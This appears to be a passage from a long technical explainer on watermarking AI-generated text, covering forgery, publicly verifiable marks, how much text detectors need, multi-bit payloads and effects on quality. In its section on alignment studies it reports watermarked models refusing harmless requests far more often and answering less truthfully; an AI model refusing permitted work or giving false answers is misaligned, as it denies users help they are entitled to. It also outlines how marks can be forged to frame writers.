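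By November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. The variation in Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's and without any refusals. Haiku 4.5 had barely changed, which remains unexplained. An unmarked Qwen model varied by 59 points, so a large variation proves little by itself. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, because the prompts were the same and a natural preference for certain digits would be unlikely to appear within two months and match another model's. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation. If that's correct, outsiders can see traces of Claude's mark, but finding them took thousands of answers per model and a comparison from before the mark was switched on.

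Queries can't show whether a mark identifies customers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that a company could give each customer a different key and later identify the source of a text by trying all the keys. The text would need no payload, and no outside test could distinguish this from a single key for everyone. Anthropic's statement that its mark doesn't identify users may well be true, but outsiders can't verify it.

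### Forged marks and false accusations

With some green-list schemes, an outsider who studies enough marked text can learn the lists well enough to write new text that the detector accepts. The false positive rate doesn't cover such forgeries, because it applies to people who write without any knowledge of the key. Even if that rate is one in a million, the chance that an accusation is wrong can be higher, because someone may have forged the mark to frame the supposed author or to make the company's model look bad.

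Undetectability gives only partial protection against forgery. An outsider can't learn a word list from an undetectable mark, since a visible preference for certain words would let a tester tell marked text from unmarked text. But Christ and Gunn also describe codes for which the company can publish the method of making codewords while the mark stays undetectable, and anyone could then produce marked text.

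A forger may not need to learn anything about the key. A mark that survives small edits also survives the insertion of "not" into a sentence, so the detector could attribute to a model the opposite of what it wrote. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a countermeasure by Feng and colleagues, who place two marks with independent keys in the same text. One mark is robust and the other breaks easily, so a text with only the robust mark has probably been edited since the model wrote it.

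Even without a forger, a real mark can lead to a false accusation. Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges a person's own text can carry the mark after Claude has edited it, so the mark shows that the model was involved but not that it wrote the text.

### Marks that anyone can check

Most detectors need the same secret key as the software that places the mark. If a company publishes the key, anyone can check texts for the mark, but also forge it. Digital signatures solve this problem for ordinary files. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures.

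Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, put such a signature into the words by rejection sampling. The software generates a piece of text, applies a public calculation to it and tries again if the result doesn't match the next bit of the signature. Each bit takes two tries on average if the model has enough choice of wording. The detector contains no secret, and Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody can forge the mark without the private key. Someone without the public key can't detect it.

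Embedding a signature requires a long text. A signature in the widely used Ed25519 format has 512 bits, so at one bit per free choice of a word, the text needs more than 500 such choices. The error correction that Fairoze and colleagues use to handle predictable passages adds to the length. A secret-key detector needs much less text because it only has to determine whether the mark is present.

A verifier also has to recover the signature exactly, so cropping or rewording the text can destroy the mark. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, later work by Fairoze and colleagues showed that a public mark can in principle be both robust and impossible to forge, but that existing ways of embedding bits in text are not robust enough to make this practical.

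*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the long signature out of the text. The company signs a short payload, 32 bits by default, and publishes the signed record in a registry. Software expands the payload into answers to many yes-or-no questions about its bits, such as whether the sum of the second, fifth and ninth is odd. Each possible next token, together with the few before it, encodes an answer to one of these questions, and the model favours tokens that encode the correct answer. A verifier collects the answers from a finished text, takes the majority for each question and compares the results with the signed records. About half the answers in unmarked text should be correct.

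Because the verifier needs only a clear surplus of correct answers, it can still detect the mark after editing has made some answers wrong. In tests with 30 prompts per configuration, the verifier accepted at least 96.7% of marked texts under each of eight kinds of editing and reuse. It accepted none of the texts in three control groups, but with 30 texts per group, this is compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 10%.

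DHMark gives up some protection against forgery. Nobody can add a false record to the registry without the company's signing key. But the simplest way to make checking public is to let anyone compute the votes, and then anyone can also write text whose votes match a payload already in the registry. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it would take further cryptographic tools. A marked passage also still passes the check after someone pastes it into another document. The verifier needs the text's public context, which can include the prompt, so a teacher who has only an essay might not be able to run the check.

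Other approaches keep the company's key secret but involve outsiders in the checking. In PVMark, the company runs its own detector and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the key. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a trusted third party that looks for statistical signs of the mark without having the key. This would fail on an undetectable mark, which by definition leaves no such signs.

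## How much text a detector needs

A single word is weak evidence of a watermark, so a detector has to add up the evidence from many words. The number it needs depends on how much choice the model had at each step. This number can be calculated exactly for Aaronson's keyed draw.

### The evidence in one token

Aaronson's score, −ln(1 − *r*), averages 1 per token in unmarked text. *TextSeal* gives the exact distribution of the winning token's keyed number *r*, and from it the average score of a marked token works out as

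Σ *p*ᵢ *H*(1/*p*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the harmonic number, not entropy. For a whole number *n*, it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. It extends to any positive *x* as the integral of (1 − *t*ˣ)/(1 − *t*) from *t* = 0 to 1.

When two words are equally likely, the average score is *H*(2), or 1.5. After *n* such choices, marked text scores about 0.5*n* points more than unmarked text, whose score has a standard deviation of √*n*. The difference reaches four standard deviations when 0.5*n* = 4√*n*, at 64 tokens. If one word has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is 0.9 × 1.07 + 0.1 × 2.93, or about 1.26, and reaching four standard deviations takes about 245 tokens. A word with a 100% chance scores *H*(1) = 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text, so a detector can't identify marked text made only of such words, however long it is.

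| Choice at every token | Entropy | Average marked score | Tokens for a lead of 4 standard deviations | Tokens to find 95% of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely words | 2 bits | 2.08 | 14 | 30 |
| Two equally likely words | 1 bit | 1.50 | 64 | 136 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 1.26 | 245 | 540 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.05 | 6,900 | 14,400 |
| One certain word | 0 | 1.00 | never | never |

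The last column is about twice the one before it because the lead is only an average. About half of all marked 64-token passages would fall short of a threshold of four standard deviations. As with green lists, the bell curve understates the false positive rate. The scores of unmarked text follow a gamma distribution, so about one unmarked 64-token passage in 4,600 would cross the threshold, compared with one in 32,000 under a bell curve. A detector can avoid this error by setting its threshold from the gamma distribution.

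*TextSeal* also proves that the lead is at least 0.645 times the text's entropy in natural units, or about 0.45 points per bit. Since noise grows with the square root of length, halving the evidence per token quadruples the text required. Predictable text therefore needs both more words and more total entropy. In the table, 64 choices split 50–50 contain 64 bits, while 245 choices split 90–10 contain about 115.

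Real models often have plenty of choice when they continue a story or news item. In *WEAVEMARK*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models continue the openings of existing documents and set the false positive rate at 1%. At 50 tokens, the detection rate was 98.1% for SynthID-Text, 99.4% for Kuditipudi and colleagues' long-key scheme and 93.0% for a green list with δ = 2. DiPmark's detection rate was 46.4% at 50 tokens and 91.6% at 200.

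The minimum length a detector needs depends on the kind of text, so these figures are a poor guide to how the same schemes would do on a chatbot's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues' detector failed to detect the watermark in most of Alpaca-7B's answers to instructions, and OpenAI's detector did worse on mathematics than on psychology.

Some tokens also carry no mark because their seed window has occurred before. In 200-token texts from Mistral-7B, Park and colleagues found that this affected 13% of tokens with a two-token window and 3% with a four-token window.

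### The best possible detector

Other ways of scoring the keyed numbers often work better than Aaronson's, which adds up −ln(1 − *r*). By a standard theorem of statistics, no test beats adding up ln *r* when the choice is between two equally likely words. At the same false positive rate, detection then takes about 34 tokens with ln *r* and 64 with Aaronson's score. But when the two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, ln *r* takes about 380 tokens and Aaronson's score about 245. The best score depends on how predictable the text is, which the detector doesn't know.

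Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, looked for a rule that works despite this ignorance. For a fixed false positive rate, they calculated how fast the miss rate falls as a text gets longer, assuming the least favourable next-token distributions within a chosen class. Aaronson's sum does relatively poorly by this measure. They derived the rule that does best by it, which is also a simple sum, and it outperformed the existing rules in their experiments.

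Their result concerns the best detector for a given mark. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, let the mark vary too and asked how well any pair of mark and detector could do. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the whole text *x*, and let α be the highest false positive rate allowed for any text a person might write. If the mark is distortion-free, the miss rate is at least

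Σ max(*P*(*x*) − α, 0)

summed over all possible texts. The reason is that a person may happen to write exactly the text *x*. To keep its promise, the detector can accept *x* under at most a share α of all keys. The marked model can try to write *x* only under those keys, but if it has to write *x* more often than that, the rest goes undetected. Suppose the model answers a question with the same sentence 90% of the time and α is 1%. Then every possible scheme misses at least 89% of the answers. Distorting the text helps only as far as it changes the probabilities. Moving ten percentage points of probability from that sentence to rarer ones lowers the minimum by ten points at most.

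In theory, a detector needs very little open text. Thirteen choices between two equally likely words give 8,192 possible texts, each with a probability below one in 4,600. At a false positive rate of one in 4,600, a perfect scheme would never miss a watermarked text of that length, whereas Aaronson's sum needs 136 tokens to find 95% of passages.

No practical scheme is likely to come close to 13 tokens. The ideal scheme treats the whole passage as a single draw, while a language model writes one token at a time. He and colleagues present their constructions mainly to prove that the limit can be reached. In the version that doesn't need the model's probabilities for detection, the detector accepts only the one text that the key prescribes, so changing a single word would erase the mark. A detector that sums scores over tokens needs more text, but the extra length helps it tolerate edits.

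### Forced words drown out the free ones

In program code or a worked calculation, the model may have a real choice at only a few tokens. The other tokens add noise but no evidence. Suppose one token in ten is an even choice and the rest are forced. The average lead is then 0.05 points per token, and it takes 6,400 tokens to reach four standard deviations. If the detector could count only the free choices, it would need 64 of them, or a text of 640 tokens.

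Researchers have tried to get that tenfold saving in two main ways. Lee and colleagues' SWEET (2023) sets an entropy threshold and leaves every token below it unmarked. With a green list, this also protects forced words from being replaced. *A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) uses the same rule for a mark with a payload, so that technical terms and fixed expressions stay as the model would have written them. When the entropy is too low, the software draws the token normally and saves the next bit of the message for a later token.

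The other approach, entropy-weighted detection (EWD), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes only the detector. TextSeal's entropy weights work this way. In the 640-token example, giving each forced word TextSeal's minimum weight of 0.1 would give a lead of 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 without weights and 4 with perfect knowledge. Meta's team found that weighting improved detection for every variant of the keyed draw they tried, often lowering the p-value by several orders of magnitude. The keyed draw already gives forced words their proper probabilities, so there is little reason to also leave them unmarked.

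With both approaches, the detector has to run a language model over the text, as TextSeal's does, to estimate where the generating model had a choice of words. This estimate can be badly wrong without the prompt. If the model was copying a sentence from a user's draft, it had no choice of words, but a detector that sees only the finished text would estimate as much choice there as in any other sentence.

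A watermark is therefore almost impossible to detect in text that a model has only proofread. Suppose a model returns an essay of 1,300 tokens with 30 corrections, each an even choice between two wordings. The corrections add 15 points to the score, but the standard deviation for the whole essay is 36. Even if the detector could count only those 30 tokens, the score would be just 2.7 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. An owner who wants to mark an existing document can have a model rewrite all of it, which creates new choices. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) studied this method, including entropy filtering in the detector as one way to strengthen the signal.

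Even with the remedies, detection still varies with the kind of text. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, tuned eight watermarking methods on a common dataset and compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. The methods did not perform consistently across the three levels.

### Marked passages in longer documents

Human writing in a document affects the score just as forced words do. If a document of *n* tokens contains *w* marked ones with an average score of μ, the lead in standard deviations is

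*w*(μ − 1)/√*n*

A passage of 200 even choices has a lead of 7.1 on its own. If the passage is pasted into a report of 12,000 tokens, the whole report has a lead of 0.9, which is well within the range of chance.

The detector can do better by scoring shorter stretches separately, as TextSeal's does. It moves each stretch along by half its length, so it tests about 960 stretches in 12,000 tokens. If one of them coincides with the 200-token passage, its p-value is about one in 3 billion. Multiplying by 960 to correct for the search raises that to only about one in 3 million. The correction grows much more slowly than the noise in a whole-document score, which is why Meta's search still worked in documents where the overall score failed.

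A search like this needs the marked words to be together. TextSeal's detector can combine several stretches, but it then has to correct for all the possible combinations, so it works poorly when the marked text is split into many short pieces.

If an editor has replaced words throughout a text, the surviving marked tokens may be scattered among unmarked ones, with no stretch worth testing separately. In Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's analysis, no test works on long texts like this if the number of surviving tokens grows more slowly than the square root of the text's length, even when the model had plenty of choice. As a rough guide, a text of 10,000 tokens would need hundreds of surviving tokens, and one of a million would need thousands. When the text is also predictable, a better test can detect some marks that Aaronson's sum misses.

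### Why an identifier needs more text

A payload that identifies one of a billion users needs 30 bits. In theory, these bits are cheap. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, proved that if a distortion-free mark can carry any of *T* messages, the lowest possible miss rate is

1 − Σ min(α/*T*, *P*(*x*))

With one message, this is the same as He and colleagues' limit. With more, the messages must share the permitted false alarms equally. Each additional bit doubles *T*, but one more even choice compensates by halving the probability of every text. If 13 even choices are enough for a yes-or-no mark, 45 are enough for a 32-bit payload. Huang and colleagues also showed that an earlier construction fell short of the limit it was supposed to reach, and they supplied two that reach it.

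Working schemes need far more text, because they split the evidence between the bits. If each token carries one bit of a 32-bit message, a 200-token text has only about six tokens for each bit. Every bit also has to be right, since a single error points to the wrong user. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested an older method, MPAC, on 16-bit messages. MPAC read 95.1% of the bits correctly from 500 tokens and 83.6% from 100. If errors were independent, the whole message would be right 45% of the time at 500 tokens and 6% at 100.

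WeaveMark reduces this loss in two ways. It first adds error-correcting bits, which turn a 32-bit message into 64 bits. It then applies ten small shifts to each token's probabilities, each favouring one half of the vocabulary, and assigns the shifts to different bits, so every token contributes a little evidence about several bits. The detector reads the direction of the first shift correctly 72% of the time, against 57% for the tenth, so the software shuffles the shifts among the bits to stop any bit from always getting the weak ones. The detector collects votes for each bit and keeps the margins, so a bit decided by 100 votes to 99 has far less influence on the error correction than one decided by 100 to 0.

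On LLaMA-3-8B, these changes raised the share of 32-bit messages recovered without error from 200 tokens from 20.8%, for the earlier scheme BiMark, to 89.8%. Park and colleagues also tried longer payloads with Mistral-7B, using at least 3,000 texts for each setting. These are the shares of messages that WeaveMark recovered in full:

| Payload | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
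| 12 bits | 97.7% | 99.1% | – | – |
| 16 bits | 92.8% | 99.0% | – | – |
| 32 bits | 48.0% | 89.4% | – | – |
| 48 bits | – | 57.8% | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| 64 bits | – | 25.6% | 78.7% | 89.3% |

In a separate test without a payload, the same scheme detected 97.9% of marked texts from 50 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%. The texts were open-ended continuations, so a payload in code or short factual answers would need considerably more tokens.

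*MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get more evidence from each token. In a simple scheme, each message has its own key, so a wrong message scores about 1 point per token, the same as unmarked text. For a single bit, MirrorMark uses a keyed number *u* for one value and 1 − *u* for the other, so that evidence for the right value counts against the wrong one. In the paper's analysis of a model with a two-word vocabulary, when both words are equally likely, a token scores on average 1.69 for the right value and 0.31 for the wrong one, twice the gap in the simple scheme. The advantage shrinks when there are more than two possible values, because they can't all be opposites.

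A payload can also make it harder to tell whether text is watermarked. A detector that doesn't know the message has to try the possibilities and keep the best match, and unmarked text will match one of them fairly well by chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, BiMark's threshold was 4.5 standard deviations with 16-bit messages and 5.6 with 32-bit ones. WeaveMark can reserve two of its ten shifts for a plain mark with no message, which keeps the threshold near 2.3 for both lengths. But that leaves fewer shifts for the payload, and the share of 32-bit messages recovered from 200 tokens falls from 89.8% to 71.2%.

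## Whether the marked text keeps its meaning and quality

A stronger mark lets a detector work with shorter texts, but it can also change the wording, and changing a single word can change what a sentence means. For example, replacing "must" with "may" in "The tenant must give notice in writing" removes the duty.

The technology writer John Gruber objected to Claude's mark in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) because he finds it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or meaning to hide clues about a text's origin. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the basic criticism is that a model should choose the word that best fits the context, and that watermarking gives up some of this precision to show where the text came from.

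But even without a mark, language models don't always write the best word, because they draw words at random. If a model gives "must" a 98% chance and "may" 2%, it will get the tenant's duty wrong in 2% of leases. A mark should therefore be judged by whether it makes this mistake more common. Under Aaronson's rule or the non-distorting version of SynthID-Text, the chance of "may" is still 2% when averaged over keys. With a soft green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2), the average is 4.3%, and the chance rises to 13% when "may" is green and "must" is red.

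Anthropic says its mark uses "low-stakes choices" such as the one between "overcast" and "grey". But the software works only with probabilities, so it can't identify which choices are low-stakes. When a model gives "may" and "must" similar probabilities, there is as much room for a mark as when it gives two synonyms similar probabilities.

### What quality measures can miss

Researchers most often measure quality by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens to which the judging model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, it is

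exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the judging model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity exposes strange or ungrammatical wording well, but a change such as "must" to "may" barely affects it. If "may" is half as likely as "must" and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a 200-token text rises by 0.35%. Dull, repetitive text also gets a good score.

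Other measures compare a text with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that the two share. Embedding measures use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts with similar content score near 1. Sentences with the same topic and almost the same words usually do too, so the two sentences about the tenant would get a high score. BERTScore compares texts token by token and has much the same weakness.

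These measures also need a text to compare with the marked one, but a model that adds the mark as it writes produces no unmarked original. Researchers can generate a second answer without the mark, but two unmarked answers to the same question also differ. A similarity of 0.85 between a marked and an unmarked answer means little unless researchers also know how similar two unmarked answers are. Translation and summarisation tests avoid this problem because people have already written reference answers.

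Human raters can notice awkwardness or a missed point that no formula would detect, but they may not know whether an answer is true. Task benchmarks check answers against known solutions. Many require only a number or a short phrase, so the model has little choice of words and the mark has little effect. A stable score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the mark preserves quality in long prose. The average score can also stay the same when marking corrects some answers and introduces errors in others.

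### Where the cost of a mark falls

With a green list, the company pays for detection by distorting the probabilities, and a larger δ buys more of one with more of the other. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, expressed this trade-off mathematically. Let *P* be the total probability of the green words before marking and *P̂* their total afterwards. Wang and colleagues measure the strength of the signal by how much the gap between green and red grows, which is 2(*P̂* − *P*). They measure fidelity by the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which for this kind of mark comes to

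√(*P* × *P̂*) + √((1 − *P*)(1 − *P̂*))

The coefficient equals 1 if the mark changes nothing. Raising the green share from 50% to 60% lowers it to 0.995. Raising the share from 2% to 12% gives the detector the same gain but lowers the coefficient to 0.978, more than four times the loss, because the model had given the green words very little probability.

A distortion-free scheme avoids this cost on average over keys. According to Huang and Wan, avoiding it over any number of answers requires a sampling rule that preserves each word's probability when averaged over keys, and an independent key for each answer. Many rules meet the first condition, but the second makes it hard for the detector to recover the right key. To address this, their method, WaterPool, uses the text's meaning to search for the key.

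The companies instead reuse their keys, which makes answers less varied. A longer seed window can restore some variety, but it makes the mark more fragile. Leaving half the choices to ordinary chance can also restore some, but the detector then needs about four times as much text.

Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, argues that the loss of variety can become a loss of quality. He rejects the view that a mark merely swaps one set of random numbers for another. He quotes the supplement to Google's own paper, which acknowledges that marked answers to the same prompt resemble one another more than unmarked ones do. The supplement adds that this could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and keeps the best. Keyvan thinks ordinary users who press "retry" are affected too.

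Keyvan also describes a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model with the paper's settings. Turrado asked five times for an account of a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five marked answers began almost the same way, with the writer's heart singing or dancing at the memory, while three of the unmarked answers had different openings. Five answers are far too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the supplement.

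Users can also check facts by asking the same question several times and trusting the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If five answers are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time, and a split vote is a sign that the answer may be wrong. If a key fixes the answer completely, as Aaronson's rule can, all five answers agree, so the majority is right only 60% of the time and the user never sees a split vote. SynthID-Text leaves some randomness, and Dathathri and colleagues found that it keeps more variety than Aaronson's rule at the same detection rate, so the effect should be smaller.

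A reused key can also give different users the same error. If the same four tokens come before the verb in thousands of leases, an unmarked model might write "may" in 40% of them and "must" in the rest. The marked model could write the same verb in nearly all of them, whether or not it is correct. Keyvan raises a milder version of this concern, that common short phrases could make unrelated texts more predictable, and notes that Google doesn't appear to have tested for it.

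### Google's trial on live Gemini traffic

The largest test of quality so far took place in Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of users' queries to a model with the non-distorting SynthID-Text mark, and an equivalent number to the same model without it. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The analysis covered about 20 million responses, marked and unmarked together.

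The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher for the marked model, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals, so the trial gave no evidence that users liked marked answers less. The two figures are one result, because Dathathri and colleagues calculated both rates as shares of all the thumbs that users gave, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount, apart from rounding.

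The trial is strong evidence against any loss of quality that users would often notice. The queries were real and varied, and random assignment means the two groups should have differed only in the mark. But the trial's precision depends on how many answers users rated. If they rated one answer in a hundred and 80% of the ratings were positive, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.35 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a drop from 80% to 79.8%.

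Thumbs-up ratings also reveal little about whether the mark preserves meaning. People rate the answer they see without knowing what the unmarked model would have written, and many would not notice a wrong "may" in a lease until much later, if at all. If the mark ruined one answer in 10,000, the thumbs-up rate would fall by at most about 0.01 percentage points, no more than the difference in the trial. Rating single answers also does not test whether several answers to one prompt are too similar.

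Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which raters saw marked and unmarked answers side by side. Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, answered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Raters compared the answers on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not the analysis included ties.

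A direct comparison is more sensitive than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating because the rater sees both versions. Still, with one verdict per question and no ties, 3,000 verdicts have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the study could not reliably distinguish a 51–49 preference from an even split. Raters' opinions of correctness also depend on what they know about the topic. Perplexity and automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either. All these results are for the non-distorting setting. In the distorting setting, SynthID-Text loses some quality, though less than a green list with the same detection rate.

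### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states without qualification that the mark doesn't change the meaning, quality or readability of an answer. In its August announcement, the company said that internal testing showed no impact on content, creativity or readability. It gave no figures and did not say which tests it ran, how many answers they covered or how it measured creativity. It cited Google's two human studies as published evidence.

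Those studies support Anthropic's claim only as far as its system resembles the one they tested. Anthropic may have chosen different settings for its version of SynthID-Text, and the settings affect how much responses vary. A loss of variety would matter most in creative writing, since a novelist who asks for ten opening lines wants ten different ones. Even if each marked response is indistinguishable from an unmarked one, as Anthropic states, ten marked responses may be less varied than ten unmarked ones.

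OpenAI tested textGrain on its frontier model Astra and, according to 樊, found no practically meaningful loss on several standard benchmarks. That wording doesn't rule out a small measurable loss, and 樊 gives no scores. Xiang Li, the technical report's first author, told 樊 that settings tuned on English can't simply be carried over to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and statistics. The entropy budget must be retuned. Good results on English benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about other languages.

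The European Commission (2026) similarly found, in a study of the field as a whole, that marking text does not significantly lower its quality. That is a reasonable summary for the distortion-free schemes, but it is harder to reconcile with some of the research on green lists.

### Studies that found damage

Several academic studies have found that watermarking makes a model's output clearly worse. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi cite 2024 work by Molenda and colleagues and by Ajith and colleagues in which marks reduced task accuracy by 10–20% and the quality of generated text by 5–15%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the companies designed their schemes to avoid the distortion that a strong green list causes.

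Verma and colleagues studied how watermarking affects alignment, the truthful, helpful and safe behaviour that companies train into their models. They tested seven models with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters, comparing the unmarked models with the same models under a green list and under Aaronson's rule. Their main experiments used a temperature of 1, while products often use about 0.7, but they also saw appreciable harm at temperatures above 0.6.

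On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, both marks lowered the scores of all four models in the main test, and the green list lowered them more than Aaronson's rule did. Scores fell on questions with one fixed answer and also on "Which animals can add numbers as well as humans?", which a model can answer correctly in many ways. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

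The effects on safety varied by model. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, gave fewer unsafe answers with a mark, but only because it had become more cautious overall. Its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, increased by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Aaronson's rule. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, while unsafe answers increased by 1.2% and 3.9%. The rate of needless refusals hardly changed in two other models, from Meta and Mistral.

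The results for Aaronson's rule are puzzling, because the rule can't change a model's average refusal rate across keys. Verma and colleagues argue that it limits the randomness of sampling and so alters the path each answer takes. The effect may arise at the start of the answer, because chat software places the same few formatting tokens before every reply. If the seed window covers only those tokens, the first word of every reply gets the same keyed numbers, and one key could favour "Sorry" over "Sure" across thousands of questions. With another key, Phi-3-Mini might have refused less often than usual.

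If this is right, the 43.5% figure applies to one key and not to the method in general, and a company could test several keys before choosing one. But it would not fully explain the results on truthfulness, because an unlucky key should hurt some models and help others, and all four did worse. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with many keys to find out. For deployed systems, the Gemini trial offers some reassurance, since a large increase in needless refusals would probably have shown up in the ratings.

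Perplexity did not reveal the harm to alignment. Verma and colleagues generated several marked answers and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, but this restored alignment no better than picking one at random. Choosing with a reward model, a network trained to score answers for qualities such as helpfulness, worked much better. The highest-scoring of two to four marked answers was about as truthful, safe and helpful as unmarked output, and the detector still found the mark.

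This remedy makes generation take two to four times as much computation. It also needs answers that differ from one another, so Verma and colleagues had to use a randomised version of Aaronson's rule, which is no longer distortion-free.

### Getting more detection for less damage

MorphMark tries to improve the green list by adjusting the mark's strength at every token. Wang and colleagues define strength as *r*, the share of the red words' probability that the mark moves to green words. They prove that the best *r* rises with the green words' original share of probability, *P*, however much weight a company gives to detection. When *P* is very small, MorphMark barely changes the choice of word. Above a threshold, *r* grows with *P*, in proportion or along a curve.

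In the lease example, when "may" is green and "must" is red, the software would leave the chance of "may" at about 2%, assuming the threshold is higher than that. The soft green list would raise it to 13%. The detector counts green words as before and needs no language model.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 400 web texts with Meta's OPT models. At a false positive rate of 1%, each of the marks below reached a detection rate of at least 99%, so the comparison is mainly about perplexity, where lower is better:

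| Method | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 10.48 | 9.01 |
| Soft green list | 11.50 | 9.96 |
| DiPmark | 11.50 | 10.27 |
| MorphMark, exponential curve | 11.36 | 9.66 |
| MorphMark, in proportion | 11.24 | 9.74 |

MorphMark removed between 14% and 31% of the increase in perplexity that the green list caused, a modest gain in fluency. The gain in robustness was larger. After random synonyms replaced 30% of the words in OPT-1.3B's texts, MorphMark's exponential version still had a detection rate of 96%, compared with 80.5% for the green list. In translation tests, BLEU differed little between the methods, and BERTScore was slightly higher for MorphMark.

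DiPmark's perplexity was surprisingly high here, matching or exceeding the green list's. The method preserves each word's probability on average over keys, so its perplexity should match that of unmarked text, as SynthID-Text's did in Google's tests. Recurring seed windows under a single key or the researchers' implementation could explain the difference.

MorphMark's advantage in these tests is also in tension with the proof by Gloaguen and colleagues that a constant δ gives the most green words for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence. MorphMark can't beat that limit, so its advantage may come from measuring damage by perplexity instead, or from the particular δ that Wang and colleagues chose for comparison.

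*WaterMax*, which Giboulot and Furon published in 2024, uses extra computing time to mark text. The model writes several drafts of each stretch of text in the ordinary way, and the software keeps the one with the highest detector score. No word's probability changes while the model is writing. The best of four different drafts scores about 1.03 standard deviations above average, which adds up to a lead of about 4.1 standard deviations over 16 stretches (1.03 × √16). Writing four drafts takes roughly four times the usual computation.

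*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) puts the mark into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so sampling works as usual with no extra delay. This also suits models that a company releases for anyone to run, because users of such a model can switch off a mark that depends on the sampling software.

MarkTune builds on an earlier method, GaussMark, which adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the weights. To test a text, the detector takes the original model and calculates the gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the text's log-probability. It then checks whether the gradient points in the same direction as the secret noise ξ (xi):

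ψ = (ξ · *g*) / (σ × |*g*|)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and |*g*| is the length of the gradient. Text that a person writes without the key is independent of ξ, so its ψ follows a standard normal distribution, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The marked model tends to write texts that the noise made more likely, which raises ψ.

More noise makes the mark easier to detect but moves the model further from the original. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is at most *C*σ²*d*, where *C* is a constant, σ is the size of the noise and *d* is the number of altered weights. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples this bound.

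MarkTune starts with weak noise and then trains the model further. The model writes texts and is rewarded for a high ψ and penalized for poor writing. The penalty keeps the model close to good human writing or to a stronger model of the same family. Such training usually penalizes departure from the original model, but that would work against the mark, which is itself a departure. When Zhao and colleagues tried the usual penalty, the result was no better than GaussMark at the same quality.

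On two open models and two writing tasks, MarkTune's marks were nearly as detectable as strong sampling marks at comparable text quality, and the models kept their performance on other tasks. MarkTune's aim is less strict than that of a distortion-free scheme, because the trained model can give words quite different probabilities from the original as long as the writing is good. A fluent text could therefore contain "may" where the original model would have written "must".

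## What rewording does to a mark, and marks placed in meaning

Most of the detection rates so far are for unedited text. But people edit a model's answers, and software can reword them in seconds. These changes weaken any mark that depends on exact words, even in the words that stay the same.

### How one changed word spoils several scores

With a seed window of four tokens, changing "The weather today was cold and grey" to "The weather outside was cold and grey" spoils the scores of five of the seven words. The score of "outside" is spoiled because the marked model didn't choose that word, and the scores of the next four words are spoiled because their windows contain it.

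If an editor changes each token independently with probability *r*, a position keeps its score only if its own token and all *h* tokens in its window survive. The probability of that is

(1 − *r*)^(*h* + 1)

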